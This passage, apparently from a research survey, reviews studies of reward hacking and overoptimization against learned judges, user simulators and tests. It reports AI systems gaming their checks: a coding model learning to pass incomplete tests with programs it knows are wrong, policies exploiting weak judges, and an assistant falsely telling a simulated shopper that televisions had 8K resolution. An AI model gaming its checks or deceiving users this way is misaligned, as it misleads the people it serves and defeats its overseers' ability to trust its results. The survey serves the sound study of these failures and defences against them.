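To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. The rule accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks as the data grew. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the rule still accounted for about 95–96%, although a plain logarithm fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The gold model again took the place of people, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

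The rule describes the highest gain that the data allow but doesn't predict how far quality falls when a developer keeps optimizing past that point. In the proofs, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, with every doubtful score pulled toward the average. Optimizing such a proxy too hard would waste effort but do no damage. Ordinary reward models lack that correction, so optimizing them too hard can reverse the gains.

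### Robots that plan against a learned judge

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested harder search on simulated robots, where the true result is easy to measure. At each moment, a planner generated 256 variations on what an imitation-trained policy would do next. A reward model (the scorer), trained on human or synthetic comparisons, rated each variation, and the robot acted on a weighted average of them. The weights were fairly even in gentle search, while in hard search nearly all the weight went to the top-scoring plans. For comparison, they also ran the policy without search, and hard search with a scorer that knew the true reward.

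| Task and labels | No search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
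| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The numbers are true returns, so higher is better. Searching harder with a learned scorer lowered them on four of the five main tasks. On the fifth, opening a window, search helped at every number of labels. On the hopper, even search with a perfect scorer did worse than no search, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls, so the learned scorer's errors can't account for all of the loss there.

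The scorer trained on 300 human labels failed fastest. Under hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the imitating policy opened it every time. One of the researchers had labeled the pairs of clips without knowing which clip was better, and 97.6% of the definite choices agreed with the true ranking, but the researcher couldn't tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart. The drawer opened in six of ten runs when Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 labels with the true order, but it never opened when they used the true order without those 55 pairs. The planner mostly had to choose between plans that differed slightly, and the scorer had learned little about such differences.

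In recorded runs, the arm pulled about ten centimeters short of the handle. Anyone watching could see that the drawer was still shut, so this was probably model-only error, even though gaps in a person's judgment helped cause it. Human labels weren't always worse. On the plate task, the scorer trained on them did better under hard search than one trained on synthetic labels for the same pairs (1,066 against 499).

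Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons left out of its training, but this test didn't reveal the problem. The human-label drawer scorer got 97% of these comparisons right, the best result of any scorer in the study. A drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels got 88% right, but its ratings of the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. Accuracy on the held-out comparisons didn't predict this correlation, which largely determined whether search would begin by helping or hurting. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal errors on held-out data withstand optimization equally well. Their proxies all learned from one gold model on one kind of task, which may explain the different result.

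Other fields have the same problem with held-out tests. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a refugee assignment program in which no way of assigning refugees to cities could improve employment over a random one. Standard methods still predicted gains of about 60%. Their theoretical examples show that a false gain can remain even if the model is accurate on held-out data and a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the decisions. This is because a new policy makes choices that are rare in the old data, and both models may have the same bias about those choices.

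Both routes to error seem to appear in the robot results. With synthetic labels, the arm moved to a corner that the training data never covered, and the scorer's estimate rose while the true return fell, which looks like extrapolation. On the plate task and with the human labels, the scorer's estimate of what the robot actually did also fell. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse, in which the planner kept choosing plans that the scorer happened to overrate, then abandoned them at the next step. The curse did real damage here because random variations on a good plan are mostly worse than the plan itself, and a scorer that chooses badly among them doesn't make up the difference.

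### Stopping before the fall

Developers often train against reward models and get better systems. In the summarization experiment, people preferred the larger trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after the researchers corrected for length. Every curve in Gao and colleagues' main experiments also rises before it falls. An imperfect model of a human judge can therefore be useful up to some amount of optimization, so whether the critics' third premise holds depends on how hard the developer optimizes.

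A developer can also stop early and keep most of the gain. Under the best-of-n formula, a policy that goes half the distance to the peak gets three-quarters of the peak gain and stays far from the region where quality falls. With the better proxy in the invented example, that means drawing 12 answers instead of 1,400.

This doesn't help if the curve never rises. With 300 or 500 labels, the drawer-opening robot began to do worse as soon as the planner started to favor high scores, and Bakshi and Bose estimate that it needed about 1,200 labels before search would help at all. On the plate task, even 2,000 weren't enough. A developer can't tell these situations apart from the proxy's score, which can keep rising in all of them. Someone has to measure quality separately, on outputs from the optimized policy. For the job seeker's assistant, recruiters could read a sample of letters from several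 stages of training, which takes far fewer verdicts than scoring every letter.

The people who check a scorer should not be the people who labeled its training data. In one test, Bakshi and Bose limited the planner's search according to how well the scorer ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. The drawer opened in five of ten runs when the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer judged those pairs, and in all ten when the other researcher did. Correcting for the many pairs that people called ties also fixed the first result, so familiarity with the labels was not the only problem.

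Developers can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose they divide a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The new comparisons add βd log k to the gain. Gao and colleagues derived this but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. The drawer experiment is consistent with this result. When Bakshi and Bose spent half of their 500 labels on the planner's own behavior, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834, which was still below the 898 achieved by the policy that didn't search.

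To keep influence error out of the updated model, the developer has to collect new comparisons each round from people who have never used the assistant.

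## Training with simulated people, tested on real people

A reward model can score a finished job application letter, but it can't supply the user's replies about which jobs they want, so an assistant that learns through conversation also needs a user simulator. Training can then go wrong if the simulator replies in ways no real user would, or if whatever scores the conversation scores it too highly. Testing the trained assistant with real people shows whether the training helped.

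### One assistant, several practice partners

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small language model, changing only the simulated user each copy practiced with. The simplest simulated user was a language model told to play someone who avoids going into detail. A second version opened each conversation with a real user's first message, and a third played a randomly drawn character, such as an impatient person. The fourth was fine-tuned (trained further) on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT.

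The 283 participants each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two unlabeled assistants side by side. For at least five turns, they picked the better reply and continued from it. The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (±4.2 points), which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (±3.8) against the untrained assistant and 57.3% (±3.8) against the assistant trained with the role-player.

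The rewards during training did not reveal this. The table compares the judges' scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, with results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. On WildBench, a different group of language models checked each answer against a list of requirements.

| Practice partner | Score with that partner | Score with the fine-tuned partner | WildBench requirements met |
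|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 60.9 | 51.1% |
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 86.8 | 78.2 | 56.6% |
| Role-player with a character | 83.8 | 80.3 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 82.5 | 82.5 | 61.5% |

The scores in the first column are in the reverse order of those in the last. Cooperative partners make any assistant look good, so a developer who chose the simulator with the highest reward would get the least useful one.

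The assistant trained with the role-player had practiced for conversations that real people don't have. Role-players write orderly, helpful follow-ups, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. The assistant had not earned its reward by fooling a simulated user into approving, because separate language models gave the scores.

The judges may also have contributed to the failure. With the fine-tuned partner, the role-player's assistant still scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet participants had no preference between the two. The tasks differed, so this comparison is loose, but some of those 12 points may reflect qualities that the judges scored more highly than people would.

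Making the simulator larger helped only if it had learned from real messages. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant on 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of WildBench tasks. For the simulator that role-played a character, replacing a 14-billion-parameter model with a newer one of 32 billion raised the figure from 61.3% to 63.3%, which was not a significant gain. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without writing more like a user.

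They also tested each assistant with simulators that weren't used in its training. The assistant trained on real messages did best with all of them, including one fine-tuned on later conversations with other chatbots. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) traces this method of testing to a 2005 proposal by Schatzmann and colleagues. Such testing is much cheaper than a trial with people and would have exposed the weakness of the assistant trained with the role-player, though it can't reveal a flaw that all the simulators share.

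The developer wasted the training, but this failure is different from manipulation. Participants liked the trained assistant as much as the untrained one, and there is no sign that it influenced their beliefs or habits. The assistant earned reward without becoming more useful to people, which supports the weak reading of the relocation claim. The strong reading remains untested, because Suh and colleagues didn't train an assistant on live users' approval for comparison.

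### When practice makes an agent worse

Failed transfer can also do damage. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks for customer-service agents, reports an experiment on "user-simulator hacking". The agent earned reward for leaving a database in the correct state, so pleasing the simulated customer earned it nothing directly. One version of the simulator gave predictable replies and the other gave varied ones.

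No real customers took part in the experiment. The agent with the predictable partner earned more reward, and sooner. But when a different language model played the customer, this agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its score with the original partner held steady. The agent trained on varied replies held steady or improved with the new customer and eventually overtook the other. *LOGIGEN*'s explanation is that an agent can learn phrasings that draw extra hints from a predictable simulator. The result resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, although this agent overoptimized against its partner rather than its scorer.

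*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws that make a simulator exploitable: agreeing with wrong answers and giving away the right one. The paper's simulator has the solution to each problem so that it can react sensibly to the agent. If it reveals the solution, the agent can repeat it and collect the reward for solving the problem. A simulator that accepts wrong answers is exploitable wherever its acceptance counts as success, because the agent can learn to sound confident instead of being correct. For example, a simulated job seeker who approves of a letter addressed to the wrong employer would teach the assistant that the employer's name doesn't matter.

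They also derive a limit on how far results in simulation can differ from results with people. Let δᵢ measure how much the simulator's likely replies differ from a real user's at turn i, let H be the number of turns, and let R be the largest possible reward per turn. Then

|real total − simulated total| ≤ R × Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed over i = 0 to H − 1

Early errors count most because they affect every later turn. If δ is the same at each turn, the limit is 15Rδ for five turns and 55Rδ for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. It grows this fast because it adds up rewards from every turn. The experiments used a single reward at the end. In that case, the same reasoning gives a limit of R × Σ δᵢ, which only doubles when the length doubles.

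To keep such errors from building up, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. But the assistant may then never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes much later.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues had an agent either help edit a document or tutor a simulated student in mathematics. They scored the documents by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

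| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed transcripts | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Practice with a role-playing simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Practice with a fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

On document editing, the agent did worse after training with the role-player than with no training. The reward was the same BLEU measure used in the test, so a faulty scorer can't explain the decline. Training with the fine-tuned simulator instead reversed the decline.

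The same larger language model played the user in both the fine-tuning dialogues and the final test. The experiment therefore shows that an agent does better when its practice partner resembles its test partner. The paper presents this improvement as the benefit of calibrating a simulator to human behavior. The result fits what Suh and colleagues found with people, but it isn't separate evidence that human data helps.

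### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the mismatch directly. They used τ-bench, a widely used test in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. They had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks, then compared these conversations with those between 31 simulators and the same agent.

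Their *User-Sim Index* averages six scores, each out of 100. Four compare behavior: style, how much information customers give at once, how they ask for clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares their ratings of the agent. For each behavior, if M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate, the score is

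100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

People were polite in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives GPT-4o a politeness score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives it a score of 7. These are averages over many customers, so a simulator could score well without resembling any one of them.

The best simulator scored 76.0 on the whole index, while separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. Simulators tended to give their details up front and to change course politely when a person would have complained. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real customers but with up to 77.8% of simulated ones, a pattern Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

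They also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations that people had rated. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and the overall experience by 18%, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had been completed. Inflated ratings don't necessarily distort training, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. They do harm if some kinds of answer are inflated more than others, and the gap between 55% and 18% suggests this could happen. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any agents, so their study identifies errors that training could exploit but doesn't show that training exploits them.

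People's verdicts aren't a perfect standard here either. Customers rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the check is too narrow, and other researchers have found faults in it. But the check is based on the database, which customers can't see, so some may have been satisfied with a change the agent never made.

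Fine-tuning on human-like text did not guarantee realism. Four specialized simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues doubt that their own simulator, which learned from open-ended chats, could follow the long instructions in τ-bench. Human data seems to help when it comes from the kind of conversation the assistant will have. Writing the study's findings into a simulator's instructions didn't help in a small trial, where the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

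### When the simulated user gives the score

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) combine the roles that Suh and colleagues kept apart. Before each message, their simulator writes a private note on what the user thinks of the last reply and rates that reply from 1 to 5. These ratings serve as the reward. The simulator was trained on real conversations, but a language model filled in the thoughts and ratings because the original users had left none.

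On 909 conversations that people had rated, the simulators' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38–0.40, compared with 0.24–0.34 for role-players. This agreement was modest, but training with the simulators still raised the share of WildBench requirements that a very small assistant met from 28.8% to 41.4%. Using a role-player's ratings as the reward raised it to 40.5%.

The advantage of fine-tuning was much smaller here than in the earlier study. With the same outside judge, the assistant trained with the role-player met 39.8% of requirements, and the one trained with an ordinary fine-tuned simulator met 40.6%. This may be because all of these practice conversations opened with a real user's message, which had improved the role-player in Suh and colleagues' study. Naous and colleagues didn't test their assistants on people, so it's unknown whether the small difference would matter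 to users.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest case to a fooled judge. A simulated shopper asked an assistant to help choose among three products, whose features only the assistant could see. The shopper then made a choice and immediately rated the service. The researchers scored a purchase that failed the shopper's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

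As training on these ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it. A real shopper who couldn't see the specifications might well have believed this too, so simulated and real shoppers probably share the error. It also does more harm than wasted training, because a real shopper who makes it buys the wrong television.

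Liang and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by showing the simulated shopper how the purchase turned out before asking for a rating. Another model predicted this outcome independently of the assistant's claims, so a false claim could no longer improve the predicted outcome. Satisfaction and true value then rose together. The training also improved real participants' outcomes and satisfaction in an online study. A simulated judge can therefore have an advantage over a live one, because it can be shown within seconds what a real customer would find out after delivery.

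### Whether realism brings in human weaknesses

The games that Dezfouli and colleagues studied suggest that a more realistic simulator may also be vulnerable to more of the tricks that work on people. Simulators of conversation are becoming more realistic. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that a new simulator, UserLM-2.0, scores 46.2% on the paper's main measure, up from 14.1% for the previous best. Real conversations still score more than 30 points higher. A simulator trained for realism also learned to raise its score on a flawed measure of naturalness while becoming easier to tell from a person. Retraining the detector as the simulator changed prevented this.

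Simulated people aren't yet persuaded in the same ways as real people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), language models' judgments of which arguments were convincing matched people's only slightly (0.08–0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. An assistant trained with simulated people might therefore learn tricks that fail on real people and miss some that work.

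In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that comes closer to real people. They recorded people's beliefs after each message from a persuasive chatbot. About half barely moved, while the rest shifted early and then drifted partway back. The simulator keeps an explicit set of connected beliefs, and each argument changes them by an amount that depends on whether the simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority. A language-model judge gave it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary role-playing simulator.

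Making the simulator more realistic removes one way to exploit it but may create another. The role-player moved toward even a naive persuader's position, while the structured simulator moved slightly away from it. An agent could no longer win by simply asserting things, which removes an error specific to the model. But the structured simulator is also built to be more receptive to a particular style of argument, as a person might be, and an agent rewarded for changing the simulator's position could learn to find that style.

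Such training can do harm if people then use the assistant. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, in which further training for persuasion made language models up to 51% more persuasive. Where training or prompting made the models more persuasive, their factual accuracy fell.

A simulator's human weaknesses matter more when it also gives the reward. In the design by Suh and colleagues, a gullible reply could affect where the conversation went, but separate judges assigned the reward. In the design by Naous and colleagues, the gullible simulated user also gives the score. They told the model that wrote the private notes to consider only faults a user could realistically notice. This makes the ratings more lifelike, but the assistant loses no reward for errors the user would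 miss.

None of these studies measured both the benefit of greater realism and any manipulation that came with it. Suh and colleagues varied realism and asked people which reply they preferred, but people can prefer a reply because it flatters them. On WildBench, their best assistant improved most in neutrality, detail and clarity, while its numerical accuracy and code correctness didn't change significantly. Liang and colleagues compared satisfaction against real outcomes but didn't vary how realistic the simulated shopper was. Williams and colleagues found manipulation, but their simulated users were scripted to be vulnerable.

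A study could measure both by training assistants with increasingly realistic simulators, giving the assistants to job seekers, and comparing their ratings with recruiters' verdicts on the letters.

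## When the agent is more capable than the model that scores it

A model of a human judge that works well for today's assistant may fail when the developer replaces that assistant with a more capable one. Wang and colleagues expect this in their survey, and describe an escalation in which policies first pad their answers, then exploit a judge's biases, and finally tamper with the tests or logs the judge relies on. Experiments only partly support this view, and one reason is that an agent can be ahead of its judge in three ways.

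### Knowledge, search and modeling

A *knowledge gap* exists when the agent knows facts the judge doesn't, such as that an employer has already filled the job. A *search gap* exists when the agent can try many outputs against a fixed judge. A *modeling gap* exists when the agent can predict how the judge will score an output before producing it.

These gaps can occur separately. A program that strings words together at random has no knowledge, but with enough tries it would find text that a fixed reward model overrates. In the earlier example, the agent wrote the odd text once in 10,000 answers, so the developer had to draw thousands of answers before it was likely to appear. An agent that could predict the judge's mistake could write the odd text on its first try.

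Replacing a live judge with a model doesn't change the knowledge gap if the model sees only what the person saw, but it does widen the search gap. The job seeker can rate perhaps 20 letters in an evening, while a reward model can score millions, with the same errors every time. A modeling gap can arise with either judge.

What a policy already tends to write limits which exploits it finds. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested whether this tendency, measured before training, predicts which of an AI judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. In one test, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer lacking the usual box around the result. A policy seeded with this pattern began exploiting the judge at step 150, after about 300 such answers had been accepted. A policy without that seeding produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned the exploit. A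 judge can therefore have a serious flaw that does no harm until a different policy is trained against it.

### Two findings about stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas and measured how well agents trained on each one scored on the true reward. Their main experiments varied the size of the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

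In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true reward favored short commutes, but the flawed formula rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

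Larger agents earned a lower true reward under five of the nine formulas. Under four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once agents reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*, and the results from smaller agents did little to predict the drop. The flawed formulas mostly correlated well with the true reward, even in the behavior of the trained agents, so a developer who checked only the correlation could have missed the problem.

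Greater capability did no harm where the formula and the true goal called for the same skills. One Riverraid formula rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was a high game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane parked at the start.

Gao and colleagues reached a different result in the same year. They optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had thought the larger policy might overoptimize sooner. The difference between proxy and gold scores, which they treat as a measure of exploitation, was also almost the same. They write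 that larger policies "don't overoptimize more". A much larger reward model gave similar results.

Both findings can hold because they describe different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved the same distance from their starting points, while Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, regardless of how far each had moved. The larger traffic agents also seem to have learned a strategy that smaller ones hadn't, whereas both language models could already write almost any text, including whatever the proxy overrated. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, a factor of five apart, so a sudden change could lie beyond their range. They considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warn that their formulas may break down for models that can.

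### Newer measurements of policy size

A more recent experiment closely matches the older result for language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weak AI judge to check answers against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models provided the reference scores. The larger policies scored higher with the panel. But when the weak judge gave credit for rubric items the policy had previously missed, the panel rejected a growing share of that credit, with a rise of about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

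The type of judge can determine whether a larger policy needs more careful handling. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter model in place of readers. When the judge was a four-billion-parameter model that reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy reached the highest peak score, but its score also began to decline soonest.

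| Policy size, in parameters | When quality peaked with the reasoning judge |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | near the end of the run, at about step 460 |
| 4 billion | around step 320 |
| 8 billion | around step 130 |

With a judge of the same size that gave verdicts without reasoning, the largest policy was still near its best at step 450. The two judges were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the early decline. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues didn't establish that this was the cause.

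Among finished coding agents, the stronger ones often exploit their tests less. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' results on tests they can see with their results on hidden tests of whether the software works. Strong and weak agents alike did well on the visible tests, but the strong ones did better on the hidden tests. An agent that can build working software has less to gain from a program that only passes the visible tests. Even the strongest agents, though, did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text. Larger models exploited less often, but under the best conditions tested the rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters.

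### A superhuman target and a weak attacker

An agent can exploit a judge far stronger than itself, as an example from the board game Go shows. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. With less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it into blunders that people would avoid, and for most of such a game KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%.

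The adversary had an advantage in search, because it could play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and in modeling its opponent, because it could run KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. It had no advantage in knowledge, since both players see the whole board. A policy trained against a reward model can search in a similar way, since the reward model doesn't change and scores every output.

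Letting KataGo search more positions per move reduced its losses but didn't prevent them. When it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One trained KataGo on examples of the known attack, another alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and the third used a different type of network. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI, each defender in the nine rounds learned to resist the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones, but not unseen ones. After the last round, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of games. With 128 times as much search, the defender still lost 42% of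 games to another attacker. The defenses did increase the computation needed to find some attacks.

These results show that a determined search can exploit even a strong fixed target, but ordinary training may not search as hard. The researchers built each adversary solely to beat one opponent, and the main attack on the original KataGo took about 2,200 GPU-days. People had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before them. A developer who limits KL divergence and stops training early gives the policy much less opportunity to search.

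### How much the judge's own quality matters

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether being more capable than the policy protects a judge from being exploited. Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. An AI judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the policy's reward rose with the judge's confidence that the solution was right. The table shows how many wrong solutions the judges accepted before training and after more than 100 training steps.

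| Judge and its size, in parameters | Wrong solutions accepted from the 0.5-billion policy | Wrong solutions accepted from the 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | **16% → 47%** | **22% → 54%** |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% → 91% | 54% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% → 76% | – |
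| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% → 99% | – |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% → 89% | – |

The policies barely improved at mathematics. On held-out problems, no pairing of policy and judge raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points, and with the weaker judges accuracy fell. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. Even the best judge accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

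To separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of its size advantage over the policy, Wang compared judge-policy pairings chosen in advance. The three-billion-parameter judge was 6.3 times the size of the smaller policy, and the seven-billion-parameter judge was 4.9 times the size of the larger one. The smaller judge lost half of its initial ability to reject wrong solutions in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. If the size advantage were decisive, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long.

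Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training generally ended up accepting fewer wrong ones. Size was a less reliable guide, since judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions. But 12 pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the judge's lead over the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as that policy did. It and a judge of the policy's own size both accepted nearly every wrong solution, so the smaller one had little room to do worse.

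This leaves open what happens when the agent is far more capable than its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one language model tries to get something past another, such as a false claim in a debate or a hidden flaw in a program. They measured how performance in each game changed with general ability, then estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed, with help from models of intermediate strength where useful. For a gap so wide that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven, the estimated success rates ranged from 9% to 52%. The 52% was for debate, where a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

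The games also differed in which side benefited from greater ability. In the debates, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no more successful. In the programming game, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, but only because stronger models' flawed programs more often worked as intended; their flaws were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues told the models which role to play and didn't train them against each other, so their estimates leave out most of the search gap.

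### Agents that learn to predict their judge

Training against a judge can create a modeling gap. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded a coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests and measured its real success with a complete set. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

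During training, Beigi and colleagues regularly showed the model a program and asked whether it worked, whether it would pass the incomplete tests, and what would explain any difference. The model first got better at judging whether programs worked, then at predicting the test results, and then at explaining how a bad program could pass, all before it cheated often. Its scores on these questions predicted later cheating better than its current rate of cheating did. Late in training, the model wrote in its reasoning that a program didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

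When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, the model switched to the remaining ones. When they based its reward on the complete tests, it largely stopped cheating but could still predict the incomplete tests, and it soon cheated again once they brought those back. A developer who fixes a reward model's errors one at a time could face the same problem, because the policy may have learned to look for errors in general.

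The judge in this experiment was a set of tests, which may be easier to predict than a model of a person. But language models learn a lot about people's tastes from ordinary text. An assistant could know, before any judge has scored it, that job seekers like praise, and could use that knowledge with a live judge or a model of a person.

### Scaling the judge with the agent

A developer can replace a model of a human judge with a larger one whenever the agent improves, which isn't possible with a human judge. Evidence suggests that a larger judge helps. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a policy with four billion parameters wrote better stories as its judge got larger, even once the judge was larger than the policy. When judges gave verdicts without reasoning, increasing the judge's size from four to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's best rating from 1,488 to 1,719. On the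 usual scale for such ratings, the higher-rated policy would win about four in five comparisons between the two.

A more accurate judge wasn't always better to train with. The judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the reference model on a fixed set of stories, but training with them produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by that same model. A different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training, and its choices didn't clearly favor either kind. Developers therefore can't choose a larger judge by accuracy alone, as Bakshi and Bose also found with their robots.

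A policy could also get high ratings despite an obvious fault. With one pairing of judge and policy, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage began with the same line. The reference model could not detect this because it compared stories two at a time, but someone who read a hundred of them would notice.

A larger human model also has a more basic limit, because a model that better predicts a person's judgment also reproduces that person's errors. In the earlier example of four answers, the imperfect model overrated the odd text by 7 points and gave it the top score of 8. Suppose that doubling the model's size halves this error. The odd text's score falls to 4.5, the flattering answer wins with 7, and the user gets an answer of quality 3 instead of 1. Further doublings don't improve the answer the user gets, because the person overrates the flattering answer too.

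Wang's mathematics judges don't have this limit, because their task was to decide whether a solution was correct, not whether a person would think so. Such a judge can become better than people, but it then no longer models them. However large it grows, it needs an outside check, like the idealized judges discussed earlier. This could be an answer key for school mathematics or recruiters' verdicts for the job seeker's letters.

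## Ensembles and pessimism as a defense

A developer who suspects that a reward model overrates odd text can train four more and check whether they overrate it too. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one model overrates will usually get lower scores from the others. The group is called an *ensemble*, and lowering a score where it is uncertain is a form of *pessimism*. The critics' fourth premise is that defenses like these leave much of the error in place.

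### Three ways to combine scores

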